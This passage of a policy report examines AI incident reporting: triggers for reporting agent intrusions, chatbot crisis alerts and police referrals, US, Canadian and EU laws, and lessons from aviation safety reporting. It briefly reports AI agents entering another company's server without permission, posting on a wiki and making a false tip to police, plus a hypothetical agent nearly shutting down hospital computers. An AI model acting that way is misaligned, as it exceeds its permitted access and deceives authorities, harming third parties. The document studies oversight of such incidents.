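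These reporting deadlines all depend on somebody looking for unplanned actions. A wider duty to report makes looking more burdensome, and could lead some companies to look less. Members of the European Parliament quoted by Benton (2026) want the AI Office to use its own powers instead of relying on companies to report themselves. For example, the AI Office could request information from each large developer about how it searches for unplanned actions, how many records the search covered and what it found, and then check a sample.

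A workable trigger for a report would be a confirmed case of an AI agent entering someone else's system without permission, whether or not it did damage. The developer or operator would have five days to send a short report to the regulator and the same facts to the system's owner. This rule would cover the entry into the furniture maker's server. It would not cover the posts on the German wiki or the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because both went through public pages that anyone may use. Companies could report such acts as a quarterly count with a few examples, and a regulator could ask for the full records when a count rises.

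## Recording alerts about a person in danger

The laws on serious incidents deal with AI systems that cause harm. An AI system can also detect that a user may soon come to harm or hurt someone else. A chatbot may then show the user a crisis line's number, or its provider may contact a friend, a parent or the police. Someone needs to be able to check these decisions too, but much of the evidence is what a person in crisis wrote in private.

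### From a message to an alert

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that look for signs of danger in ChatGPT conversations. Trained staff assess the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The next step depends on who seems to be in danger.

| Alert | Who decides | Threshold | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
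| Crisis line's details, shown to the user | The chatbot | Signs of distress or a risk of self-harm | Nobody else hears of it |
| Message to a trusted contact | A trained reviewer | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | That suicide came up, with no transcript |
| Message to a parent with a linked account | A trained reviewer | Possible signs of acute distress in a teenager | Only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe |
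| Report to the police | Trained staff, after a deeper investigation | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Not specified |

Only the crisis-line referral is fully an emergency intervention, because the chatbot makes it without waiting for human review. Review slows the other alerts, but it makes someone accountable for each one. It should also stop fabricated alerts, such as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

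A trusted contact is an adult the user chose in advance who has accepted the role. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the user first sees a message that ChatGPT may notify the contact. If the user does not see this message, OpenAI does not send the conversation to a reviewer or notify the contact. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. The notice tells the contact what the system detected and warns that the system may have misread the conversation. Garmin's Autoland gave no warning that it might be wrong when it announced that two pilots could not fly, although both were healthy.

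CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that OpenAI does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. OpenAI keeps a trusted contact's details for as long as the trusted contact feature needs them, and sometimes longer for legal or security reasons. Its description of the feature sets no fixed period for keeping the reviewer's decision or the conversation that prompted it, so a user who wants to challenge an alert should ask for the records early.

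### The account OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that an automated system flagged posts about gun violence and about a dozen employees reviewed them. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that it had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for telling the police.

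OpenAI later changed its approach. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the company promised to tell the police about credible threats even if the user names no target or time. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026), a cybersecurity specialist, writes that OpenAI also said it would refer the same account if it discovered the account today. Bruno cautions that nobody can be certain a report would have prevented the attack.

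The same posts would therefore lead to the opposite decision under the new threshold. Reviewers need to know which threshold staff applied. They also need records of cases in which staff decided not to act, because a count of police reports would leave out the Tumbler Ridge account.

### Whether a company has to call the police

US federal law permits a report to the police in an emergency but does not require one. A federal statute (18 USC 2702) generally bars companies that carry or store communications for the public from disclosing the contents. One exception lets a company disclose the contents to a government body if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's policy on government requests for user data (2026) uses a similar test. Congress wrote the original statute in 1986 for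 services such as email, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a conversation with a chatbot.

The statute does not require companies to report how often they use the exception. The Attorney General must tell Congress each year how many accounts' data the Justice Department received this way, but that figure leaves out disclosures to local police.

The 24-hour limit in California's SB 53 does not help here, because a user's violent plans are not in themselves a critical safety incident.

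Canadian privacy law also says companies "may" disclose personal information to the authorities when they see a risk of significant harm, but leaves the decision to them, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for not alerting the police. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general has also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code.

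Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbots to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone, and to direct the user to immediately available human help. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new regulator would issue guidelines on when a company should notify the national police force, the RCMP. Companies would also have to report their own criteria for contacting the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). Neither account mentions a binding duty to report a particular user or a deadline for doing so.

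Parliament could still add one. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that on 5 December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, which will consider amendments in the new year. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* says officials estimated in June that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up. On that schedule, the guidelines would not appear before about the end of 2028.

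Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities "promptly" if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The article doesn't specify a number of hours, and it is debatable whether a chatbot that stores conversations is a hosting service. The duty would usually not cover a user who is a danger only to themselves, because it applies only to suspected crimes.

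### What the yearly counts cover

American states have focused on referrals to crisis lines. By mid-2026, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted 12 states with laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship. All 12 require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people.

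California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) adds a yearly report. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets it beside two newer laws:

| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the operator counts | Crisis referrals in the previous calendar year | The same | The same |
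| Where the figure goes | State Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes it | Operator's public website | Operator's website and app |
| When | Every year, beginning 1 July 2027 | By 31 December each year | No date stated |
| Personal information | Barred from the report | Barred from the report | No express bar |

California's first reports will cover referrals made in 2026, so operators should already have been counting them for 11 months. As worded, Oregon's law would also require its first report, due by 31 December 2027, to cover 2026, which is before the law takes effect.

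California counts the referrals an operator issues, not the people who receive them. If a chatbot shows the same user a crisis line's number five times in an evening, the total can rise by five. A company whose chatbot shows it once and keeps it on the screen would report a lower figure for the same user, so comparisons between companies are unreliable unless the companies explain how they count.

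### Ten thousand referrals at two companies

Suppose two companies each handle a million conversations a year, and the user is at serious risk in 6,000 of them. Each company makes one referral in each of 10,000 conversations. All the figures are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals reported to the state | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Referrals to users at serious risk | 5,400 | 1,800 |
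| False alarms | 4,600 (46% of referrals) | 8,200 (82%) |
| Missed emergencies | 600 (10% of emergencies) | 4,200 (70%) |

The state would publish the same number for both companies, although Company B misses seven times as many people in danger. SB 243 limits the California report to the referral count and a description of the company's protocols, so Company A could not include its better results, though it could publish them on its own website.

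A false alarm matters less when it leads to a crisis line referral than when it leads to a police report. Someone shown a crisis line's number by mistake can ignore it, and the laws deliberately require referrals for people who express suicidal thoughts but may not be in immediate danger. A company could reasonably accept thousands of unnecessary referrals to avoid missing a few hundred people, but it could not defend the same error rate if each alert sent officers to somebody's home.

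Reading the 10,000 referred conversations would reveal each company's false alarms but none of its missed emergencies, which are among the 990,000 conversations that were not referred. A random sample of 10,000 of those would contain about six missed emergencies at Company A and 42 at Company B, a large enough difference to show clearly which company missed more. But somebody would have to read thousands of private conversations, nearly all from people in no danger. Sampling conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold would probably find more missed emergencies with less reading, although it would overlook people in danger whose conversations scored far below it.

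### A record of each case

A case record lets a reviewer examine a single decision. For an alert to a trusted contact, it might look like this hypothetical entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detection | 4 December 2026, 22:14; detector version 12; possible suicide risk |
| Notice to user | 22:15, that ChatGPT may notify the contact |
| Review | Opened 22:31 by reviewer R-07; criteria version 5 |
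| Findings | States a plan: yes. Means available: unclear. Intends to act soon: yes |
| Decision | Notify the contact; no threat to others, so no police report |
| Message sent | 22:46, standard text 3, by SMS |
| Later information | 5 December: user objects that the passage came from a short story |

This record shows that the company acted within 32 minutes and that the reviewer applied the current criteria. Someone has to read the conversation itself to judge whether the reviewer should have recognised the passage as fiction.

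California will soon require companies to keep some of those conversations. The law, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

From 1 July 2027, *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators to act if they find a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. They must notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. They may not notify the parent if doing so could expose the child to serious harm. An earlier draft from the California Legislature gave operators 12 hours to notify a parent, but the final law changed this to "as soon as practicable". The law does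 not require operators to call the police.

An operator that notifies a parent must keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. The same duty applies if the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. If the operator offers only the crisis-line connection, the duty does not appear to apply unless it later learns of such harm. It also does not apply when the detector misses the danger and nobody tells the company what happened, so the law preserves evidence of alerts to parents more reliably than evidence of missed emergencies.

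### Privacy for a person in crisis

People who expect a company to store their worst thoughts and show them to strangers may stop sharing them, including with a chatbot that would have directed them to help. Noor Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that users were angry to learn that OpenAI scanned conversations and might report some of them to the police. Their anger makes this deterrent effect plausible, but it does not show how many people stopped seeking help. The record could also harm the user after the crisis has passed. OpenAI's policy allows it to disclose user data under valid legal process, so a conversation kept to check the company's conduct could later become evidence against the user. A breach could expose the conversation to an employer or an abusive partner.

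If the company deletes the conversation, nobody outside it can establish whether it ignored a clear warning. The user also loses the evidence needed to prove that an alert to their family about suicide, or a police visit, was a mistake. Bruno opposes a blanket duty to report disturbing conversations because it would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but he also objects to a private reporting threshold that nobody can examine.

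The two sides conflict less over the decision record than over the conversation. The times, criteria and decision are enough to check whether staff followed the rules and how quickly they acted, and a company can store this record under a case number instead of a name. A reviewer needs the user's words only to judge whether the decision was right, and can do that for a sample of cases and for every complaint.

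Some companies and laws already restrict who may read a user's words. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and makes them work in secure systems. Adam's Law requires independent audits, and chatbots already on the market must have their first by 1 January 2029. The operator must give auditors access to the documents they reasonably need, but it may require them to read the documents on its premises and forbid copying. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* notes that companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032.

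Telling the user about an alert is another safeguard. ChatGPT warns an adult before it alerts a trusted contact, and Adam's Law requires the operator to tell a child that it is notifying a parent. OpenAI's published account of police referrals does not promise to notify the user. An immediate warning could help someone who is planning an attack, which is a reason to delay the notice, not to omit it. US wiretap law takes this approach. A judge must normally ensure that the people named in an order are notified within 90 days after the surveillance ends, but can postpone the notice for good cause.

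A company should notify the user before it deletes the evidence. If the user is an adult, the company could keep the relevant part of the conversation for 180 days after a police referral and tell the user by day 90, unless the police show a good reason to wait. The user would then have three months to object. An objection or a postponed notice would suspend deletion. If a reviewer decides against an alert, the company could keep the same material for 180 days without telling anyone outside the review team, so that the evidence is still available if the danger proves real.

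## Separating reports for accountability from reports for learning

A company can use the record of a chatbot alert to judge the reviewer who sent it, or to improve the criteria that the reviewer applied. A reviewer who fears discipline may leave out doubts that the company might need to improve those criteria. Aviation deals with this problem by separating reports for accountability from reports for learning, and a single emergency can produce both.

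### Two reports from one flight

Suppose an American pilot smells smoke in the cockpit on Tuesday 1 December 2026. She leaves her assigned altitude of 9,000 feet without waiting for clearance, and the smoke clears on the way down. The controller then assigns her 6,000 feet, but she is busy with a checklist and levels off at 5,500 by mistake. She lands safely.

The pilot must tell air traffic control about the first descent as soon as possible, and the FAA can ask her to justify it in writing. She can also describe the whole flight to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs.

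| | Report to the FAA under section 91.3 | Report to ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Accountability | Learning |
| Who files | The pilot in command | Anyone who chooses to |
| Trigger | An emergency departure from a flight rule, if the FAA asks | Any actual or potential safety problem |
| Deadline | None stated | 10 days to qualify for relief from penalties |
| Reporter's name | Stays on the report | NASA removes it |
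| Use for punishment | Allowed | Barred, except for accidents and crimes |
| Readers | FAA officials | NASA analysts, who publish findings without names |
| Success | The FAA can judge whether the emergency justified the departure | Someone fixes a hazard before it causes an accident |

According to AOPA, the FAA started the programme in 1975, after investigators of a 1974 airline crash found that people in the aviation system were not sharing information. The FAA soon had NASA receive the reports instead, because it expected people to send more information if they could stay anonymous.

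The FAA's advisory circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a report form with a strip for the pilot's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to her as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything in the report that could identify her.

To avoid a penalty for levelling off too low, the pilot must prove that she sent the report within 10 days. Under the circular, the 10 days run from when she knew or should have known of the violation, so the deadline is Friday 11 December if she noticed the mistake in the air, or the 14th if she could not have known until 4 December. NASA's own summary counts from the event, so the 11th is safer.

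Even then, the FAA may find that she broke a rule. It waives only the fine or licence suspension, and only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She must also have had no finding against her in the previous five years.

The first descent was deliberate, so this waiver probably does not cover it. She has to defend it to the FAA as a response to the emergency. This limit matters to anyone copying ASRS for AI, because a waiver for inadvertent violations might exclude many emergency interventions. A robotaxi that crosses a solid line to miss a cyclist, for example, does so because engineers designed it to.

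The protection covers only the report. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (14 CFR 91.25), an FAA regulation with the same title as the circular, bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in enforcement. But the FAA can still act on the event if the controller's records show the plane at 5,500 feet. If the plane had crashed, NASA would have sent her report to the FAA and the NTSB with her name still on it.

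### Protection for a company's data

ASRS mainly protects individuals, whereas most AI reporting duties fall on companies. A closer model for AI logs is Flight Operational Quality Assurance, a US programme for data that airlines collect from their flights. According to the US Department of Transportation, the FAA will not use data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline sends the FAA aggregate data, which the agency uses to monitor safety trends.

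A robotaxi company could accept similar terms for its emergency manoeuvres, but the word "deliberate" would be difficult to apply. If the company knows that its cars brake for steam and leaves the software unchanged for three months, it has deliberately kept operating them that way, even though no single stop is deliberate. An AI version of the programme should therefore withdraw protection from faults that the company knew about and did not address.

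Airlines also have a programme for reports from their own staff. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that a committee from the FAA, the employer and usually the union votes on whether to accept each report. If all the members accept it, the FAA generally takes no action against the reporter, but a rejected report can lead to enforcement. An AI developer could use such a committee when an engineer reports leaving a test connected to the internet. The committee would make it harder to use a report to escape punishment for misconduct, but the engineer would have to file without knowing how it would vote.

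### Investigations that do not assign blame

Accident investigators also work to prevent repeat accidents, and they don't have to rely on voluntary reports. International aviation investigations follow Annex 13, a set of standards from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the annex's central rule, that the sole objective of an investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still assign blame or liability, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so in separate proceedings.

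The investigators have much longer to report than most AI reporting rules allow. IFALPA's pilot guide, *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), lists deadlines of 30 days for a preliminary factual report and 12 months for a public final report. If the work takes longer, they publish a statement on each anniversary.

The UK plans to apply the same idea to self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to appoint inspectors whose main purpose is to understand and reduce the risk of harm. They may investigate an incident that could have caused damage but didn't, so an emergency stop that avoided a collision could qualify. They can demand data, search premises under a warrant, and interview a witness before the police do. Lying to them can lead to two years in prison.

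The inspectors may not give an opinion on blame, but they may make findings from which others could infer it. For example, they could report that an operator switched off a warning six weeks before a crash, but could not conclude that the operator was negligent.

A separate regulator will handle penalties. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a government call for evidence from December 2025, proposes a "data-sharing firewall" that stops this regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. The regulator could still share its own information with the inspectors, which would spare companies some duplicate requests. It would not see what an engineer told the inspectors, but it could demand the car's log from the company.

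None of this has been tried on the road yet. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

### Where the rules mix the purposes

Under the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, serious-incident reports are meant to provide early warning of dangerous patterns, make providers accountable, allow authorities to order corrections in time, and build public trust.

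One report can start all of these processes, but the provider writing it has conflicting incentives. An early warning is most useful when it includes suspicions that may turn out to be wrong, but a provider that could face a penalty or a lawsuit has a reason to leave them out. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so the provider can at least send the facts before it states a cause.

UNECE's *UN R157* (2022) records that safety monitoring was ranked ahead of liability as a purpose of the rules for the DSSAD, the data recorder in automated cars. The British government nevertheless expects the recorder to help with insurance claims. It can help to show whether the human or the system was driving, but not why the car braked.

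Serving both accountability and learning distorts a log less than it distorts a written account. A recorder makes the same entries whether an engineer or a judge will read them, but a person may write differently for each. It therefore makes sense for the two processes to share logs but keep personal accounts separate.

### The argument over candour

The case for protection is that people who fear punishment report less, so hazards stay hidden. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to separate the AI Act's incident reports from liability and create independent investigators. It warns that without separate institutions, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. Immunity from fines would not remove every reason to under-report, because companies may also fear exposing trade secrets (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026).

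One objection to confidential reports is that they can let a company satisfy a duty without answering to anyone it harmed. The FAA raised a related objection in the 1970s, arguing that the broad immunity then attached to ASRS reports prevented it from enforcing its rules properly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* finds no adequate way to ensure that private analyses of AI incidents lead to public accountability. It suggests releasing part of the data or sending regular summaries of trends to oversight bodies.

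Secrecy can also hinder learning. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion to both the public and the EU's AI Office. The public statement prompted Anthropic's search, and a confidential report would have had the same effect only if the AI Office had quickly passed on the lesson.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the law protects employees and holds companies to account. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to EU Regulation 376/2014, which combines compulsory aviation reports with the removal of names and a "just culture". This means that people are not punished for honest mistakes but still answer for gross negligence and deliberate violations. The paper suggests a similar approach for Article 73.

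Human reports would still matter even with extensive automatic monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An engineer who notices a fault needs protection from the employer as well as from the regulator.

Removing names from a report would protect an engineer better than it would protect a frontier developer. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so other details could reveal which company was involved.

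Companies could still face penalties for concealment, as Cruise did. The UK Act likewise makes it a crime to withhold required safety information about an automated vehicle. A more serious offence applies if the information would have revealed a higher risk of a kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

### What happened when reporting rules changed

The best-known evidence for protecting reporters comes from Danish air traffic control. In 2001 Denmark made controllers' reports confidential and largely free of punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase cannot separate the effect of protection from the effect of the new duty. The figures also don't show how many incidents still went unreported.

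Other figures compare compulsory reporting with voluntary reporting. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cite two examples:

| Comparison | Voluntary reports or earlier investigations | Compulsory reports |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to patients in New York hospitals | 176 reports to a national voluntary system over a similar period | 11,028 reports to the state, 1998–2003 |
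| US crashes involving driving automation | 42 crashes that NHTSA investigated, 2016–2021 | 522 crashes that NHTSA recorded, July 2021 to May 2023 |

The hospital gap is about 63 to one. Differences in what the two systems counted may explain some of it, but it is so large that the legal duty probably mattered. The crash figures are weaker evidence, because NHTSA investigates only some of the crashes it hears about and the number of cars with driving automation was growing.

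More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. New York used its data to write new procedures to prevent surgery on the wrong patient or body part, and such cases fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, the drop could easily be chance.

These results apply only partly to AI companies. A controller who reports a mistake risks their career, while a company weighs possible fines, lawsuits, lost customers and the chance that someone else will reveal the incident. The hospital figures are a closer comparison because hospitals are also organisations. These figures suggest that AI companies would report far less under a purely voluntary system, but they do not show whether protection would make compulsory reports more honest.

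A better test would keep the reporting duty the same and give protection to some companies before others. Researchers could then compare the reports with an independent record, such as logs from the outside systems that AI agents accessed. A rise in the share of known incidents that companies reported would be much stronger evidence than a rise in the number of reports.

### Hybrid proposals

Dixon and Frase propose compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports of events that organisations are not required to report, and reports from the public. They also propose an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Combining these sources is sensible because each covers gaps in the others. A company may know about an intrusion that its victim never noticed, and a rejected job applicant may spot discrimination that the provider missed.

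But whether a report is compulsory does not determine how an authority may use it:

| | Can lead to punishment | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | NHTSA crash report | EU aviation report under Regulation 376/2014 |
| Voluntary | Company's public statement about a break-in | ASRS report |

A hybrid system for AI therefore needs a rule on use for each type of report.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues treat penalties and protections as part of a reporting system's design. They would initially require reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and make reports of lesser harms voluntary. They warn that a broad or vague duty could discourage participation or overwhelm the system with poor data. Their division limits the reporting burden, but there is also the most to learn from severe events, so these need the independent investigators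 that Dixon and Frase propose.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favours a similar mix of compulsory and voluntary reports, and would let the government keep them confidential to protect proprietary information. This confidentiality is reasonable as long as the government still publishes what happened and who was harmed.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving those who report near misses protection from liability, or credit with the regulator for acting in good faith. Credit is the safer choice. Suppose a company reports in March that its agent nearly shut down a hospital's computers but doesn't fix the fault, and the agent shuts them down in June. The March report may be the best evidence that the company knew of the danger, and a broad liability shield could keep that evidence from the patients.

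The proposals also differ on how much detail a report should contain. *Beyond Predictable Paths* would replace most narrative with standard categories, each broad enough to contain many reports, and vary the level of detail depending on whether a report is for publication, technical reproduction or court. This protects privacy and makes reports easier to count. But a new kind of failure may not fit any category, and ASRS forms include a section for a narrative. A confidential body could collect the narrative and publish only the categories.

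### One death, two reports

Suppose that by February 2028, when the Dutch dispatching agent diverts an ambulance and a caller dies, an independent body already collects confidential reports about AI in emergency services. A dispatcher writes to it that she corrected three similar rankings in January and told nobody, because her manager counted each correction against her.

The provider's accountability report goes to the market surveillance authority. The two reports could divide the facts as follows:

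| Fact | Accountability report | Learning report |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did, and on what information | Yes, with exact times and the log | Yes, without details that identify the patient |
| Software version and ranking rule | Yes | Yes |
| Who approved automatic diversions | Yes | No |
| Three corrections in January | Yes, from the log | Yes |
| Why the dispatcher told nobody | No | Yes |
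| Engineers' untested ideas about the cause | No, until they have evidence | Yes |
| Repairs and other corrective steps | Yes | Yes |

The January corrections are the hardest to assign to one report. They are the most useful warning for other ambulance services, but they also suggest that the provider or the operator could have acted before anyone died. Because they are in the log, they belong in both reports. If facts became protected once they appeared in a confidential learning report, a company could shield the most damaging evidence against it by including it there.

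The dispatcher's explanation stays in the learning report, so the caller's family may never read that the manager's policy discouraged the dispatcher from speaking up. The authority can still ask the ambulance service how it treats corrections and demand the written policy.

If the family sues and asks the court for the learning report, a "confidential" label would not by itself stop a judge from ordering its release. Legal protection varies, even for official investigations. Annex 13 generally reserves certain investigation records for safety use, but a designated authority may release them if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to that and future investigations. The UK Act makes it a crime for inspectors to disclose information without authority, but leaves later regulations to settle whether the information is admissible in court. In the United States, eCFR's *How may I submit safety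 or security information and have it protected* explains how aviation information can be protected through designated programmes, which submitters can propose themselves.

A law for AI reports should bar courts and regulators from using a learning report to prove fault, with an exception for crimes and deliberate harm. A judge could read the report in private and release a passage if a victim's family needed it and could not get the information elsewhere. The law should also state that logs, contracts and other existing records remain available from the company.

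Practical arrangements can add to the legal protection. The dispatcher should send her report directly to the independent body, because her employer might have to hand over any copy it held. If the body returns her contact details and keeps no copy, as NASA does, it cannot later reveal her name from its files. The family's lawyer can still call her as a witness and ask what she saw on 7 February.
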